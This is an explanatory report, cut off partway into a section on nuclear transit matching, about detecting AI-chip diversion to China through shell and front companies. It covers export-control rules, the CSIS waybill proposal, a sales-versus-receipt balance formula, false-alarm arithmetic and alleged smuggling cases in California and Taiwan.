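# Detecting Shell and Front Companies in AI Chip Supply Chains by Matching Sales Against Deliveries

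## How AI chips are sold, shipped and recorded

AI chips are processors that data centres install by the thousand to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the chips that export controls target are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, a Californian company. Nvidia designs the chips, and contractors, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. The United States restricts where these chips may go, and the restrictions affect China most. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the rules.

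A buyer barred by the rules can have another company place the order. That company gives the seller an acceptable name and address, the seller ships the goods, and they then go on to a place not recorded in the seller's books. Sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one declared or authorised is called diversion. Published estimates of the number of chips diverted differ by more than a factor of ten.

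One way to look for diversion is reconciliation, or matching, which means comparing two independent records of the same goods and explaining every difference. Accountants do this when they check a company's cash book against its bank statement. For AI chips, the two records would be the sales that sellers list and the deliveries that recipients confirm. Whether this can work depends on which documents the trade already produces, who writes them, and what they leave out.

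### One order, from designer to data centre

Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia wants 512 GPUs, in 64 servers of eight, and buys them through an ordinary chain of suppliers. The operator is the end user, the party that will install and use the chips. It sends a purchase order to a local reseller, which orders from a distributor in Singapore, which orders from a server maker, which buys the GPUs from Nvidia. This creates four orders, each with its own buyer, seller, price and order number, and the companies have no general duty to put a common reference on them.

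Nvidia is the first owner of its GPUs, though it may never hold them, since contractors make and package them. It invoices the server maker, and ownership passes at the point set in the contract, often when the goods leave the dock. After that, Nvidia depends on others to learn where the chips go. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), a note in its latest annual report, separates direct customers, which buy from Nvidia itself (server makers, distributors, some large cloud companies), from indirect customers, which buy through them. In the fiscal year to January 2026, Nvidia recorded 22% of its revenue under one direct customer and 14% under another, but a direct customer is not necessarily the company that ends up running the chips.

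The server maker owns and holds the GPUs. It fits eight into each chassis, records which GPU went into which machine, and invoices the distributor. The distributor may own the servers for a week without handling them, because it can ask the server maker to ship them straight to Malaysia. It invoices the reseller and sends the manufacturer a sales report that lists the product, the quantity, the reseller and sometimes the end customer. Manufacturers often tie rebates or special prices to named end customers. This gives the distributor a reason to file the report, and occasionally a reason to name a customer who qualifies for the discount when someone else is paying.

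The reseller owns the servers next, again perhaps only on paper, and invoices the operator. Meanwhile a freight forwarder, a firm that books transport and handles shipping papers for others, holds the goods in its warehouse but never owns them. The main document at this stage is the air waybill, which serves as the carrier's receipt and sets out the terms of carriage. It lists a shipper and a consignee, the party named in the shipping documents as receiver of the goods. The consignee may be the reseller's warehouse, a customs broker, or a contractor who will install the machines, rather than the end user. The same shipment often has two waybills because forwarders pool the cargo of several clients. The house waybill lists the real shipper and consignee. The master waybill, between forwarder and airline, lists the forwarder as shipper and its local agent as consignee, so a person with only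 the airline's files would see one logistics firm shipping goods to another.

If the servers leave from the United States, the exporter or its forwarder also files an electronic export declaration with the US government. The declaration lists the seller, any intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee, the tariff code, the value, the weight, and either a licence number or the reason the shipment needs none. In a routed export transaction, the foreign buyer's own forwarder collects the goods and can file the declaration. In that case, the seller did not write the record of where its goods went. If the servers leave from Taiwan or Mexico, where much of the assembly happens, there is usually no US filing, only a declaration to the local customs service. US licensing rules can still apply to these shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU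 Remote Access* (2026) that the United States keeps a worldwide version of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

When the goods arrive in Malaysia, the importer or its broker files an import declaration that lists the importer, a tariff code and a value. Goods that only change planes, or that sit in a free-trade zone, may need much less paperwork. A driver then delivers the pallets and someone signs for them. The signed receipt is evidence that a person at an address accepted a certain number of pieces on a certain day, but of little else. Ownership passes to the operator, or to a leasing company that finances the purchase but never takes physical possession of the machines.

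The last record, registration for warranty and support, is optional. If the operator registers its servers, the manufacturer learns where those particular machines are. A company that plans to resell the servers has little reason to register them.

### Where the bill goes and where the chips go

The addresses on these papers can differ for lawful reasons. A group with data centres in six countries may buy everything through one purchasing company, based where it has its bank accounts and tax advisers. The delivery address may belong to a contractor in a second country who assembles racks. The place of use may be a hall that the operator rents in a third country. The customer who uses the computing power may be in a fourth country, since data centres rent out their servers over the network.

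Singapore is the best-known case. Nvidia used to break down its revenue by billing address, and its annual report for fiscal 2025 attributed $23.7 billion, or 18% of the total, to Singapore. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia said that customers centralise their invoicing there but the products almost always go elsewhere. *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, uses 2025 statistics to show a wider gap, with Singapore accounting for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% of the chips being in use there. The exact size of that gap means little because the first percentage is a share of money and the second a share of chips, but it is undisputed that Singapore's share of sales exceeds its share of chips. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November 2026 that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded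 as sales to Singapore never enter the country. He added that the government knows how the chips that stay are deployed.

Nvidia's latest annual report does not list Singapore revenue separately. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the company began sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and recast earlier years to match. Under the new method, all countries outside the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025, whereas Singapore alone had accounted for $23.7 billion that year by billing address. The chips' destinations had not changed, but an American cloud company that pays through a Singapore subsidiary now counts as American. Nvidia believes this gives a better picture of its customers' geography, and for an investor it probably does.

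The change is less helpful for finding diverted chips. Nvidia assigned its fiscal 2026 revenue of $215.9 billion by customer headquarters, with $149.6 billion going to the United States, $42.3 billion to Taiwan, $19.7 billion to China including Hong Kong, and $4.3 billion to everywhere else. In the same note, Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location. It estimates that 76% of data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

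So a gap as large as Singapore's is almost useless for detecting diversion. Nearly all of it may be ordinary invoicing, and a few hundred servers on their way to China would not show in it. Detecting them requires checking whether each consignment reached the destination listed in its papers.

### Chips, boards, servers and racks

Sales and delivery records do not match directly, because the goods are counted in different units at different stages. Nvidia sells a package of silicon and memory, mounted on a board. A server maker typically puts eight of them into one chassis. For the larger Blackwell systems, the customer orders a whole rack, which holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays. The word "chip" is also ambiguous. A Blackwell data-centre GPU has two large pieces of silicon in one package, so a factory that counts pieces of silicon will record twice as many chips as a customer who counts GPUs.

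In the invented order, Nvidia's ledger lists 512 GPUs and the server maker's lists 64 servers. The air waybill gives a number of crates and a weight, and the customs declaration lists computers and a value. All of these records can be correct. Multiplying the number of servers by eight can give the wrong number of GPUs, because some models take four and a server can leave the factory with empty slots. If a diverter removed the GPUs in a warehouse and delivered 64 bare chassis, none of the recorded counts would change. Newer systems are bulkier, but they can also be taken apart. *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, from HeadTopics, recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons and would not fit in a backpack. That is true of the whole rack, which can be separated into trays, and the trays into boards.

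Each GPU board and each server chassis has a serial number, and the server maker's build record shows which eight GPUs were installed in which chassis. An investigator who finds a single GPU can therefore trace it back to the chassis, the invoice, the distributor and the customer the distributor named. Without serial numbers, two batches of 512 identical GPUs look the same on paper, so a distributor could deliver one batch to a real data centre, divert the other, and produce the same signed receipt for both.

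The documents with the widest coverage are the least likely to carry serial numbers. The table lists what each type of document normally includes.

| Document | Who writes it | Parties it lists | What it counts | Serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Buyer, seller, delivery address | Product codes | No |
| Invoice | Seller | Billing and delivery addresses | Product codes, price | Sometimes |
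| Distributor sales report | Distributor | Reseller, sometimes end customer | Product codes | Depends on the contract |
| US export filing | Exporter or forwarder | Seller and consignees | Tariff code, quantity, value | No |
| Air waybill | Carrier or forwarder | Shipper and consignee | Pieces, weight | No |
| Import declaration | Importer or broker | Importer, foreign supplier | Tariff code, quantity, value | Rarely |
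| Signed receipt | Recipient | Whoever signed | Boxes or pallets | Rarely |
| Warranty registration | End user or reseller | The registrant | Single machines | Yes |

Serial number records also become outdated. When technicians swap faulty GPUs between machines, the build record no longer matches what is in the chassis unless someone updates it. The serial number on the outside is on a label, which can be reprinted and replaced. The GPU also stores a serial number electronically, which is harder to alter but can be read only when the machine is switched on.

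### Which exports need a US licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based. The main classification numbers are 3A090, for the chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send these to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and to send them anywhere for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed for public inspection on 16 November, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November,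 with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the transactions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case and considers how well each country's own export controls work, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The invented Malaysian order needs a licence now, but at the start of November it would have needed one only if the operator had a parent in China or another embargoed country.

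The same rule also covers computing power that customers rent remotely. Wherever the data centre is, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the centre will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. Holland & Knight explain that the exporter is presumed to have known if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its checks on its customers. Exporters can also apply for licences to sell chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China itself. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, include a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to US customers,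 and checks by the recipient against unauthorised remote users. HeadTopics cites data from the House Foreign Affairs Committee that put approvals for Chinese companies at nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. These chips may not all have been delivered, but an advanced Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre is no longer proof of smuggling by itself. Establishing whether it was smuggled would require the model, the serial number and the licence.

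### Shell, front and shelf companies

These rules require a seller to know who the buyer is and who is behind it, so a barred buyer needs to hide both. It can use three kinds of company to do this, each of which hides something different from the seller.

A shell company is a registered company with little or no business, staff or assets of its own. The seller cannot see its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The register may list only a hired director and an address that hundreds of other companies share. Most shells are lawful, and they are common in the AI chip trade because developers often set up a new company for each data-centre project so that lenders can take security over that project alone. When such a company orders its first servers, it has no trading history and hardly any staff, so it looks much like a smuggler's shell.

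A front company has real or apparent business and acts for a concealed principal, which provides the money for the chips and will receive them. The front may have an office, engineers and even a working data hall, so a seller who checks whether the customer exists will be satisfied. BIS holds that the law has always covered such arrangements. Holland & Knight report that the preamble to the agency's November rule says the existing control on exports "for" a Chinese-headquartered company also applies when that company is the indirect purchaser. The agency advised firms that had read the control more narrowly to disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's assertions about past data-centre deals contestable. A seller has to find out that there is a principal before it can consider the legal question.

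A shelf company is one that someone registers and leaves dormant until a buyer uses it to appear established. For example, a new buyer can use one to meet a distributor's requirement that customers have been registered for at least three years. Company-formation agents sell shelf companies openly, and some purchasers want them for ordinary reasons, such as bidding on a tender that sets a minimum age for bidders.

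The categories overlap. If a barred buyer acquires a dormant five-year-old company with a rented desk and gives it a website and a sales manager, it is a shelf company because it sat dormant before the purchase, a shell because it has few assets, and a front because it hides the buyer.

Blacklists are weak against all of them because they identify companies by name. HeadTopics reports that in November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries, after authorities had investigated Megaspeed for more than two years over possible diversion to China. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule would extend controls from certain listed companies to their affiliates without naming each one, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January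 2027. Even if the rule were in force, a seller would have to discover the ownership link before acting on it.

### Two records instead of one

Every company that writes a document in the chain has something at stake. The distributor wants the sale and perhaps the rebate, the reseller wants its margin, and the forwarder wants to move the cargo and get paid. None of them gains by asking whether the end customer is real. If the distributor wrote the only record of that customer, a single false line is enough to hide a diversion.

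A second record, from the recipient, provides a check on the seller's because the recipient has different interests. A company that confirms the arrival of 64 servers takes on some responsibility for them. Its auditors may want to see them among its assets, its tax office may ask about the import, and an inspector may come to count them. If a smuggler has used the name of a genuine data centre, the data centre has good reason to say that it never ordered or received the goods.

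Suppose a seller will record a false destination with probability *p*, and the named recipient will confirm it with probability *q*. If the two decide independently, a false sale passes the comparison with probability *pq*. If *p* and *q* are both one in ten (numbers chosen only for illustration), that is one in a hundred, compared with one in ten for the seller's record alone. But if the smuggler owns the recipient, *q* is 1, and the recipient's confirmation adds no protection.

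A 2024 proposal from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applied this idea to AI chips. Two records are harder to falsify than one when the people who keep them have different interests, but a front company can remove that safeguard by using its own warehouse.

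## Matching recorded sales against confirmed deliveries

In the CSIS proposal, *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (April 2024), Barath Harithas followed smuggled chips through four stages, from the first purchase to the last transfer between countries, and concluded that they generally become harder to find along the way. He thought tracing them was impractical once they had left their first port and passed through a few more countries, so he wanted the checks to come early. He also wanted regulators to approve sellers and carriers in advance, since blacklisted companies can close and reopen under other names.

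Each sale of controlled chips would get a digital waybill, an authenticated electronic transport document. Handlers would scan its unique identifier, such as a QR code, whenever the goods changed hands. The waybill would list the goods, their quantity, value, origin and destination, and the logistics provider (the forwarder, courier or carrier), with space for customs officers to sign after an inspection. The buyer would have to choose a preapproved logistics provider and name it at the point of sale, or the seller would cancel the order. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says* quotes the central requirement, that these providers report to BIS every month "on any consignments not received within a specified timeframe of two to four weeks". BIS would then spot-check the vendors involved. Harithas expected the reports to point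 to front, shell and shelf companies as well.

The proposal does not specify who has failed to receive the goods. A provider could report that the goods never reached its warehouse, which would expose a buyer who named an approved carrier and then sent a different van. Or it could report that it collected the goods but has no confirmation from the consignee. Harithas describes discrepancies between recorded sales and actual shipments, which fits the first case better. But a scheme that checked only collections would not detect goods that disappeared on the road from the airport, so it would need a scan at both collection and delivery.

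To be approved, a logistics provider would have to disclose five years of incidents and violations, pass a financial audit, screen its staff and cargo, and favour direct routes over routes through third countries. These requirements would keep out a forwarder that a smuggler had recently set up. A shelf company would be old enough, but it would have no cargo history. Harithas also proposes giving providers that submit to audits faster customs treatment after a year, and giving distributors and resellers a share of the fee for each waybill. The fee is an odd incentive, because it would pay a distributor for every waybill it issues, including those for customers it should have turned away.

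Harithas chose not to propose a register of individual chips, so his waybill identifies only a consignment. He recalls that Intel put a serial number in each Pentium III processor in 1999 and dropped the feature from later models after a privacy backlash. The comparison seems weak, because the Pentium III went into personal computers, whereas companies buy AI servers and server makers already record which GPU they put in which chassis. A system that identifies only consignments would also miss a distributor who delivers 64 cheap servers under the waybill for 64 expensive ones.

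He calls his findings mostly qualitative, and he expects that smugglers will forge waybills and that shell companies will get past the checks. He claims only that the scheme would make smuggling more expensive. Whether it would also find smugglers depends on the bookkeeping, which he leaves to others.

### From a list of sales to an unexplained difference

Somebody has to hold both the sales records and the delivery records. This could be a BIS analyst or an outside auditor, provided the companies agree to hand over information they keep from their competitors.

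The analyst first links records that describe the same machine. In the invented Malaysian order, the same 64 servers appear on three successive invoices, so adding up the invoices would give 192. Matching the chassis serial numbers corrects the count to 64, and the analyst can then list each server with its last recorded buyer, its waybill and a blank field for the delivery receipt. The server maker's build records show which GPUs each server contains. If the consignee's receipt lists only pallets, the analyst has to link it by waybill number and can count only boxes, not servers.

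The next step is a balance, much like those that regulators of nuclear material, chemicals and taxed goods already use. For each consignee and each period, usually a month, the analyst calculates

*U* = *O* + *S* − *R* − *D* − *T*

where *S* is the number of servers that sellers recorded as sold to the consignee during the period and *R* is the number whose arrival the consignee confirmed. *D* covers documented returns and cancellations. *T* is the number of servers still in transit, and within the time limit, when the period ends. *O* is the opening balance, meaning all servers from earlier sales that were still unconfirmed when the period began. *U* is the mismatch, the part of the difference that none of this explains.

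The calculation includes an opening balance because a server sold in one month and received in the next adds to the second month's receipts but not to its sales. A consignee that begins October with 10 servers outstanding, buys 64, confirms 58 and cancels 2, with 8 still on the way, has a balance of 10 + 64 − 58 − 2 − 8 = 6, so six servers need an explanation.

Returns are easy to count twice. If the consignee confirmed a server and later sent it back, the server is already in *R*, so *D* must leave it out. Otherwise the server would be subtracted twice, which would cancel out another server that is actually missing.

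Totals can also balance by accident or by design. If six servers from another order arrive at the same address and the consignee confirms them too, *U* falls to zero even though the original six are still missing. Comparing serial numbers prevents this error. The analyst would find six machines sold but not received, and six received with no recorded sale to this consignee, and would have to account for all twelve.

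Most of the remaining differences will have ordinary causes. Customs may be holding a pallet over a tariff code, or the airline may have put 60 servers on one flight and four on the next. A warehouse clerk may have typed the letter O for a zero, or the reseller may have counted GPUs while the data centre counted servers. Each cause leaves some evidence, such as a customs notice, a second flight's waybill or a nearly identical serial number. The analyst should ask for that evidence before closing the query, because a smuggler can also claim that customs is holding the goods.

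If no such evidence turns up, the analyst asks the logistics provider for its scan history, which shows the servers' last recorded location, and asks the consignee whether it ordered them. If the answers conflict, or nobody replies, the seller can hold the consignee's next order while BIS visits the delivery address and the vendor. Visits cost far more than emails, so it matters how many queries with innocent explanations reach this stage.

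### Late deliveries and false alarms

Diversion is probably much rarer than late delivery, so a missing receipt is only limited evidence of diversion. Suppose smugglers divert 100 of 10,000 consignments, and 90 of those 100 have no receipt when the time limit runs out. If 3% of the other 9,900 are late, that adds 297 legitimate consignments. The monthly reports would then contain 387 consignments, of which 90, or 23%, were diverted. Inspecting these would still be much better than inspecting consignments at random, since only 1% of all consignments were diverted.

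These figures are invented, but the relationship between them is general. Let *d* be the share of consignments that smugglers divert, *m* the share of diverted consignments that lack a receipt, and *h* the share of honest consignments that are late. The proportion of flagged consignments that are diversions is then

*dm* / (*dm* + (1 − *d*)*h*)

When *d* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates. If all 100 diverted consignments lacked a receipt, instead of 90, the proportion would rise only from 23% to 25%. If smugglers diverted 10 consignments instead of 100, the proportion would fall to about 3%. Carriers can measure *h* from their own files, but nobody knows *d*.

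Reducing false alarms from late receipts helps much more, and the simplest way to do that is to wait longer before flagging a consignment. If only 0.5% of honest consignments still lack a receipt after eight weeks, there are about 50 false alarms alongside the 90 diversions, and the proportion of flagged consignments that are diversions rises to about 65%.

A longer limit gives smugglers more time to move the goods. Monthly reporting adds to the delay, because a consignment that passes a four-week limit the day after one report is not reported until the next. BIS might first hear of it after eight weeks, or after twelve with an eight-week limit. By then the servers could be running in another country, and the smuggler could have closed the company that bought them.

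An analyst can use both limits. At four weeks, all 387 consignees get an email, and at eight weeks the roughly 140 that still have no receipt get a visit. Receipts for about 250 honest consignments arrive in between. However, the email also warns the smuggler, who may respond by producing a receipt.

### Diversions that leave a mismatch

The example assumes that 90 of the 100 diverted consignments lack a receipt. That would be reasonable if smugglers mostly took goods before they reached an honest consignee. A driver might collect servers at the airport and take them to another warehouse, or a buyer might give the name of a genuine data centre that never placed the order. In both cases there is a record of the sale but no receipt. Matching also reveals a shortfall if 64 servers leave and 60 arrive, as long as the person who signs for them counts them and has no part in the theft.

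Documented losses need the same scrutiny as returns. Harithas imagines a smuggler who reports chips lost at sea, leaves them anchored just below the surface, and has a party of recreational divers "discover" them. The example is fanciful, but a false report that a pallet was stolen from a lorry would work equally well. An analyst who accepted the report would subtract the pallet from the balance, which would remove the mismatch.

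A consignee that is part of the scheme can sign for the goods and then send them on. Sales equal receipts, so *U* is zero, and the diversion begins after the last entry in either record. Delivery timing doesn't help the analyst either, because the goods arrived on time.

A domestic buyer can achieve the same result by buying servers supposedly for use in its own country, accepting them at a local address, and later exporting them undeclared or declared as something else. Because the original sale is domestic, the seller has no export to report. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that a US warehouse replaced the Nvidia markings on equipment with labels for a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Comparing Nvidia's sales with exports of Nvidia products would miss equipment shipped under that label.

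Some sales may never appear on the seller's list. Harithas points to small resellers that buy surplus stock from larger distributors and lack the staff and experience to check their customers properly. If such a reseller is outside the scheme and sells eight servers for cash, there is no record of the sale and no receipt, so the balance is zero. The manufacturer would notice only if the reseller had to account for every serial number it bought.

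So the value of *m* depends on how smugglers work. Prosecutors described two large schemes in detail in late summer and autumn of 2026, and in both, the servers seem to have arrived at the destinations listed in the paperwork.

### Earthmade and the Keelung servers

US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the Los Angeles area, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). The scheme allegedly ran through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). These allegations come from an indictment and have not yet been tested in court.

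One transaction in the indictment is detailed enough to test the formula. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China. If that is right, the servers travelled to Malaysia as declared and then left again. A signature in Kuala Lumpur would have been easy to get, and the balance would have been zero, with 27 servers sold and 27 received.

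The email gave prosecutors the link to China, but the bank records are also suspicious. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies. A shipping company normally charges for moving cargo and does not pay the seller for it. They may have had an innocent reason to pass on a customer's money, but the indictment treats the payments as part of the scheme. Under Harithas's proposal, logistics companies would write the monthly reports to BIS, and one that was also paying for the servers would have no reason to report any missing.

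Preapproval might have kept the two companies out, especially if the financial audit covered payments made on behalf of clients. But that would have depended on an auditor reading bank statements, and matching would have contributed little. BIS also had no licence application to compare with the delivery, because exporters did not then need a licence to send these servers to Malaysia or Singapore.

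The Taiwanese case began with a domestic sale. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people with breach of trust and document forgery, including an employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two employees of the Taiwan unit of Supermicro, a US server maker. They charged a ninth person in a related case, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The alleged scheme centred on Flying Tiger Technology, which Focus Taiwan describes as a server sales company. Its president is among the accused, and the man in charge of the company is a fugitive.

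Flying Tiger had passed several checks before it received anything. Nvidia had put it on a list of approved customers. On 8 September 2025 the company declared that it was the end user, would install the servers in Taiwan, and would not export them to anyone under US sanctions. It gave the location as a hall rented from a Taiwanese data-centre operator. Orders of eight or more servers require a site visit, so staff from Nvidia and Supermicro went to the hall two days later. UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, the fullest published account of the indictment, reports that the buyer passed off a price quotation as its lease and concealed that the space was too small for the order.

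Supermicro approved the sale of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips and delivered them in batches of 2, 64 and 64, in January and March 2026. Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger had a trader export them in these shipments:

| Date in 2026 | Servers | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly from Taiwan to China |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia to China |
| February, two shipments | 24 | Through Indonesia to China |
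| Left Japan on 11 April | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong to China |
| Stopped before export | 56 | Intended for Japan |

The first four rows add up to 74 servers, the number that prosecutors say reached China. Flying Tiger took delivery of all 130, so an analyst comparing sales with receipts would have found no mismatch in any month. A check based on lateness would also have failed because the servers were exported so quickly. In January, 42 servers left Taiwan in the same month that Supermicro delivered them.

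A comparison with export declarations would have been more useful. Flying Tiger had stated that it would install the servers in Taiwan, so any export of them contradicted that statement. If a consignee exports *X* servers after delivery, *R* − *X* should still be on site. By the end of February, that number was zero out of 66. Customs would have needed serial numbers on the export declarations to calculate this, because a different company was handling the exports and its name would not have led back to Flying Tiger's order.

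Taiwanese customs officers became suspicious of the last 56 servers, stopped them and asked for a licence for strategic high-tech goods. The trader allegedly assembled the supporting documents by pasting together pages from Supermicro's website. According to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*, the investigation began by accident when coast guard officers working on a drug-smuggling case noticed the false export papers. A routine comparison of declared end use with later exports might have raised suspicion in January, but only if the trader had described the goods truthfully.

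Neither case shows that most smugglers obtain receipts. Prosecutors may find schemes that leave a lot of paperwork more easily than they find a stolen pallet, and two cases are too few to estimate *m*. But the two cases allegedly involve hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers, and matching sales against receipts would probably have detected none of those servers.

### Tracing a server back to its first buyer

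The same records can also help when an investigation starts with a server found in China. The investigator uses the serial number to identify the manufacturer's customer, then asks that customer for its receipt and the name of whoever took the server next. The investigator repeats this with each recipient until one has no document or has one that turns out to be false.

Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, has carried out the first part of such a trace. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. Three days later, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Gigabyte said that the serial numbers belonged to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company did not name the customer and said it did not know how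 the equipment had got to Shanghai.

*Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*, from the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET, reports that Bloomberg found the serial numbers in Chinese financial papers. Reuters separately found Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million in AI computing equipment that companies had used to raise finance, much of it listed at the same data centre. A borrower might list machines it does not have, but an invented serial number would be unlikely to match one in Gigabyte's shipping records, so whoever wrote the papers probably had access to the machine or its documents.

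A lender has good reason to want to know which servers it has financed and where they are, because it cannot repossess a server it cannot identify. That reason holds whatever the exporter has told the authorities, so a loan file is a useful second record for an investigator.

Gigabyte traced the server within three days of Bloomberg's report, but about a year after shipping it. The trace stops at the Malaysian customer, which may have diverted the server itself, sold it to someone who did, or been deceived about a later buyer. Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore cloud company, had diverted the hardware, and Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Gigabyte believes it later sent the same Malaysian customer other servers in smaller quantities. The obvious next step would be to look for those servers using the serial numbers in Gigabyte's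 files.

Tracing could also measure how well matching works. For every server that turns up in China, an investigator can check whether the declared consignee had confirmed its arrival. If 45 out of 50 such servers had a signed receipt, *m* would be closer to 10% than 90%. The sample would be skewed towards servers that are easy to find, but the estimate would still be better than a guess.

### Who signs the receipt

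Matching works much less well than in the earlier example if most diverters can produce a receipt. The table uses the same 10,000 consignments and 100 diversions, but varies the share of diversions without a receipt and the share of honest deliveries that are late.

| Diversions without a receipt | Honest deliveries late | Consignments flagged | Share that are diversions | Diversions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
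| 90 of 100 | 3% | 387 | 23% | 10 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.5% | about 140 | 65% | 10 |
| 10 of 100 | 3% | 307 | 3% | 90 |
| 10 of 100 | 0.5% | about 60 | 17% | 90 |

Even in the third row, a flagged consignment is about three times as likely to be a diversion as one chosen at random, so a missing receipt still justifies a phone call. The bigger problem is the 90 diversions in the last column, for which someone has signed. Waiting longer means BIS troubles fewer honest companies, but it doesn't help detect those diversions.

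The earlier probability *pq*, that a seller records a false destination and the recipient confirms it, needs a similar correction. If the smuggler controls the recipient in a share *g* of the false sales, the probability becomes *p*(*g* + (1 − *g*)*q*). With *p* and *q* still at one in ten and *g* at 90%, this is 9.1%, compared with 10% for the seller's record alone, so the receipt barely lowers the probability.

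A receipt from somebody other than the consignee would help if the smuggler does not control that person too. The logistics provider is the obvious candidate, and Harithas's approval process gives it something to lose. But he lets the buyer choose the provider from the approved list, so a smuggler needs only one that will cooperate. If the seller or BIS chose instead, the smuggler would not know in advance which company to corrupt. Buyers would object to losing control over their freight, perhaps reasonably, since they often have contracts with particular forwarders.

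The owner of the data centre could confirm the delivery instead, but in the Keelung case prosecutors accuse a project manager at the data-centre operator of helping to make the rented hall look genuine. They also accuse people at the distributor and at the Taiwan units of Supermicro and Nvidia. The formula treats each company as a single party with one set of interests, but a smuggler needs help only from the employee who fills in the form. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, which reports the prosecutors' press release, puts the illicit gain at $21.2 million on 74 servers, or about $287,000 each. The two Supermicro employees received sales bonuses of roughly $63,000 and $84,000, together about half the gain on one server.

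Customs officers are more independent of the sale, and an import declaration with serial numbers would confirm that particular machines had entered the country. But Harithas is wary of relying on customs officers. He rates a smuggler's chance of avoiding detection through bribery as high, and gives the average pay of a customs inspector in Malaysia as $9,336 a year. The alleged profit per server in the Keelung case is worth about 30 years of that salary. Like a receipt, an import record also does not show what happens to the goods afterward.

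An in-person visit isn't conclusive either. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case in the United States allege that inspectors counted dummy servers, EconoTimes reports. But inspectors need an address to visit, and even a false delivery receipt can give them one. A smuggler who has to provide a receipt must maintain a consignee at a real location, with someone willing to sign for machines by serial number. If the servers are gone when an inspector arrives, the consignee, having signed for them, has to explain where they went.

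## Delivery matching for nuclear material, chemicals and taxed goods

For decades, governments have compared dispatches with receipts for nuclear material, chemicals that can be used to make weapons, and alcohol and tobacco that have not yet been taxed. During the Cold War they also did this for exports of sensitive technology. These systems show how often honest records disagree and what makes people file receipts.

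### Nuclear shipments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Plant operators report every change in their stock to a national authority, which passes the information to the IAEA in an inventory change report. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the state must send this report within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change took place. When uranium moves from one plant to another, the IAEA receives a report from the shipper and another from the receiver. It uses software to try to pair the two reports, a process known as transit matching.

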